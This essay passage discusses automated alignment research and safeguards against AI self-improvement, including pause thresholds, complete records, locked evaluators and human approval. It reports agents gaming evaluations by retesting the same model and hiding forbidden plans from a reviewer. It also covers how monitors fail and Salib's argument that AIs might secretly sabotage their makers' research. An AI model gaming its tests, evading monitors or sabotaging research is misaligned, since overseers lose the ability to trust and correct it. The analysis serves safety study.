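Yudkowsky's prediction that AI designers would help "not at all" with alignment now looks wrong, at least for problems that researchers can measure. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

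In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader experiment in August 2026 on ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and then train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program tested the model. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train on a stronger model's answers.

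For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − starting score)/(1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has made a quarter of the possible improvement. The program combined three to five such scores by their geometric mean, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. A method that achieves 80%, 10% and 10% gets a combined score of 20%, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. If a method brings no improvement on one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

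For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, giving an agent a human idea to start from didn't improve its results.

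In the experiment closest to a seed AI's situation, a weaker model had to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had produced a set of only about 2,400 examples that raised the early version's score in simulated conversations to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

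The main experiment included a check meant to reject any method that damaged the model's general abilities, but it could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent had copied a test's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

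They also chose failures for which good tests already existed. An unfamiliar failure has no test, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would get far fewer tries at fixing them. Christiano had described a similar limit. AIs can help a great deal when an experiment can check the answer, but it is much harder to know whether they have helped when only human judgement can check it. A seed AI's most important goal may well be something only human judgement can check.

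### Pausing when improvement speeds up

Developers who let AI improve AI could at least decide in advance when it must pause. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent". The AI would count its improvements, and if they suddenly came much faster, it would pause and alert the programmers, who would use the delay to finish teaching it to be friendly. He meant the pause to be temporary, not a permanent limit on the AI's intelligence.

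This protects against one accident, in which an AI becomes far more capable before its makers have finished working on its goals. It fails if the AI can edit the counter, or if a single improvement matters more than the previous thousand. A gradual acceleration could also escape notice. If improvements come 10% faster each week, no single week's change looks alarming, but after a year they are coming about 140 times as fast. The programmers would need to limit the overall speed as well as sudden changes.

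Even with a fixed limit, people can disagree about whether a system has reached it. Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that, as she reads Anthropic's policy, its "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed." A warning that people can dispute for several months would be too slow for the rapid takeoff that Yudkowsky had in mind.

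Developers also need something useful to do during a pause. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for specific kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks. When developers exceeded one, governments or others would give them incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as making further automation safer or putting existing AI to wider use. These incentives would have to outweigh the advantage of continuing the research.

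### Keeping a complete record

*Creating Friendly AI* also proposed a flight recorder. It would save every input to the AI, so that people could replay the program up to any earlier state. If something went wrong, they could look for the change that caused it and restart from a version before that change. They could also check whether a programmer had tampered with the AI.

The recorder doesn't stop a bad change, and it can't reverse anything the AI has done in the outside world. It also works only if the AI can't alter it. Exact replay is harder on modern hardware, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can grow. Saving complete copies of the weights at regular intervals would partly solve this.

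But a developer can record far more than anyone can read. Raj reports that Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agents take it, and blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. Reading all the flagged transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 people working full time. People therefore rely on other AI systems to pick out the parts of the record that matter, and a fault shared by the agents and the monitor could go unnoticed.

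### Fixing the goal or the evaluator

Another compromise is to let a seed AI rewrite everything except its goal, or everything except the evaluator that accepts or rejects its changes. Lenat did this on a small scale in EURISKO after one of its rules had started crediting itself with other rules' discoveries, and most newer self-editing agents also have parts they can't change. A locked evaluator keeps a system from getting bad changes accepted by lowering the standard they have to meet.

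However, a lock protects a goal even if the goal is wrong, so the makers need a way to open the lock that the AI can't use. Fixed tests also become less useful as the AI improves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The company therefore based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An evaluator that never changed would have approved every later model on those tests, even though the results no longer showed what the models could do.

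The calculator problem applies here too, because the lock binds only the system that contains it. If a seed AI with a locked goal writes a new system from scratch, nothing forces it to copy the goal or the lock. The makers would have to prevent the AI from running any new system that hadn't passed the same evaluator.

### Approving every version

Human approval is the most flexible of these safeguards, because people can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. It also lets them study each successor before it helps build the next one. Its weakness is that people don't review versions much faster when AI produces them faster.

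If a new version takes ten weeks to build and two to review, the review adds a fifth to the time. If AI then makes building ten times as fast, the cycle falls from twelve weeks to three, two of which are review. A developer that skipped the review could now go three times as fast. The faster the AI works, the more a developer gains by turning the review into a formality or handing it to another AI.

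The approval also has to come before a new version of the seed AI starts work on the next one. The Indian Express reports that much of the acceleration METR found came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. A company that reviews a model only before selling it may already have used it for months to build its successor. When that work starts, outsiders may not even know that the model exists.

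### Would an AI hold itself back?

All these safeguards assume that an AI would improve itself if nobody stopped it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) disputes this. Many writers on AI risk argue that people should hesitate to build a more capable AI because it may not share their goals. Salib points out that an AI has the same reason to hesitate before building a more capable successor.

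Copying the AI's official goal into its successor might not help. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, which were always scarce during training. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra ones were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as well as chests. A successor trained for the same reward as its predecessor could learn yet another goal. The predecessor couldn't easily copy its own learned goal either, because it would have to find that goal among billions of weights.

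Salib thinks an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning its successors.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without pausing | High |
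| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it has the other two abilities | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He considers the third row by far the most likely. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of AI, and nobody has solved alignment, so he expects AIs to gain the abilities in that order too. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs were roughly as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way." If AIs solved alignment first, that would suggest the problem was easier than it looks, which would be good news for people as well.

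An AI that recognises the risk might still decide to take it. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal by staying as it is, 100 by building a successor that shares the goal, and none by building one that doesn't. It should go ahead if the chance of success is above 10%. If its developer is about to replace it anyway, staying as it is might be worth only 1 unit, and then any chance above 1% is enough. People who understand the risks of AI keep building it for similar reasons. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people do, perhaps by showing each other their code, though this would work only if they could read that code.

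Salib's argument also doesn't cover how developers now build successors. He excludes narrow tools that don't understand their own goals, and accepts that people might use such tools to improve AI. Claude is far from narrow, but people still choose its research projects and ask it to do the work. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable successor might threaten an AI. Much more capable models have since taken on a quarter of Anthropic's research, and progress has sped up. Perhaps these models have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, and so no reason of this kind to refuse to help build one.

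If an AI did have such goals, its reluctance would protect those goals and not necessarily anything people care about. Salib suggests that AIs might also stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He sees a possible benefit in this, because it could prevent a disaster. But an AI that secretly sabotages its makers' research is already beyond their control. Its reluctance would also last only until it learned to align successors with itself, after which it could improve as fast as it liked.
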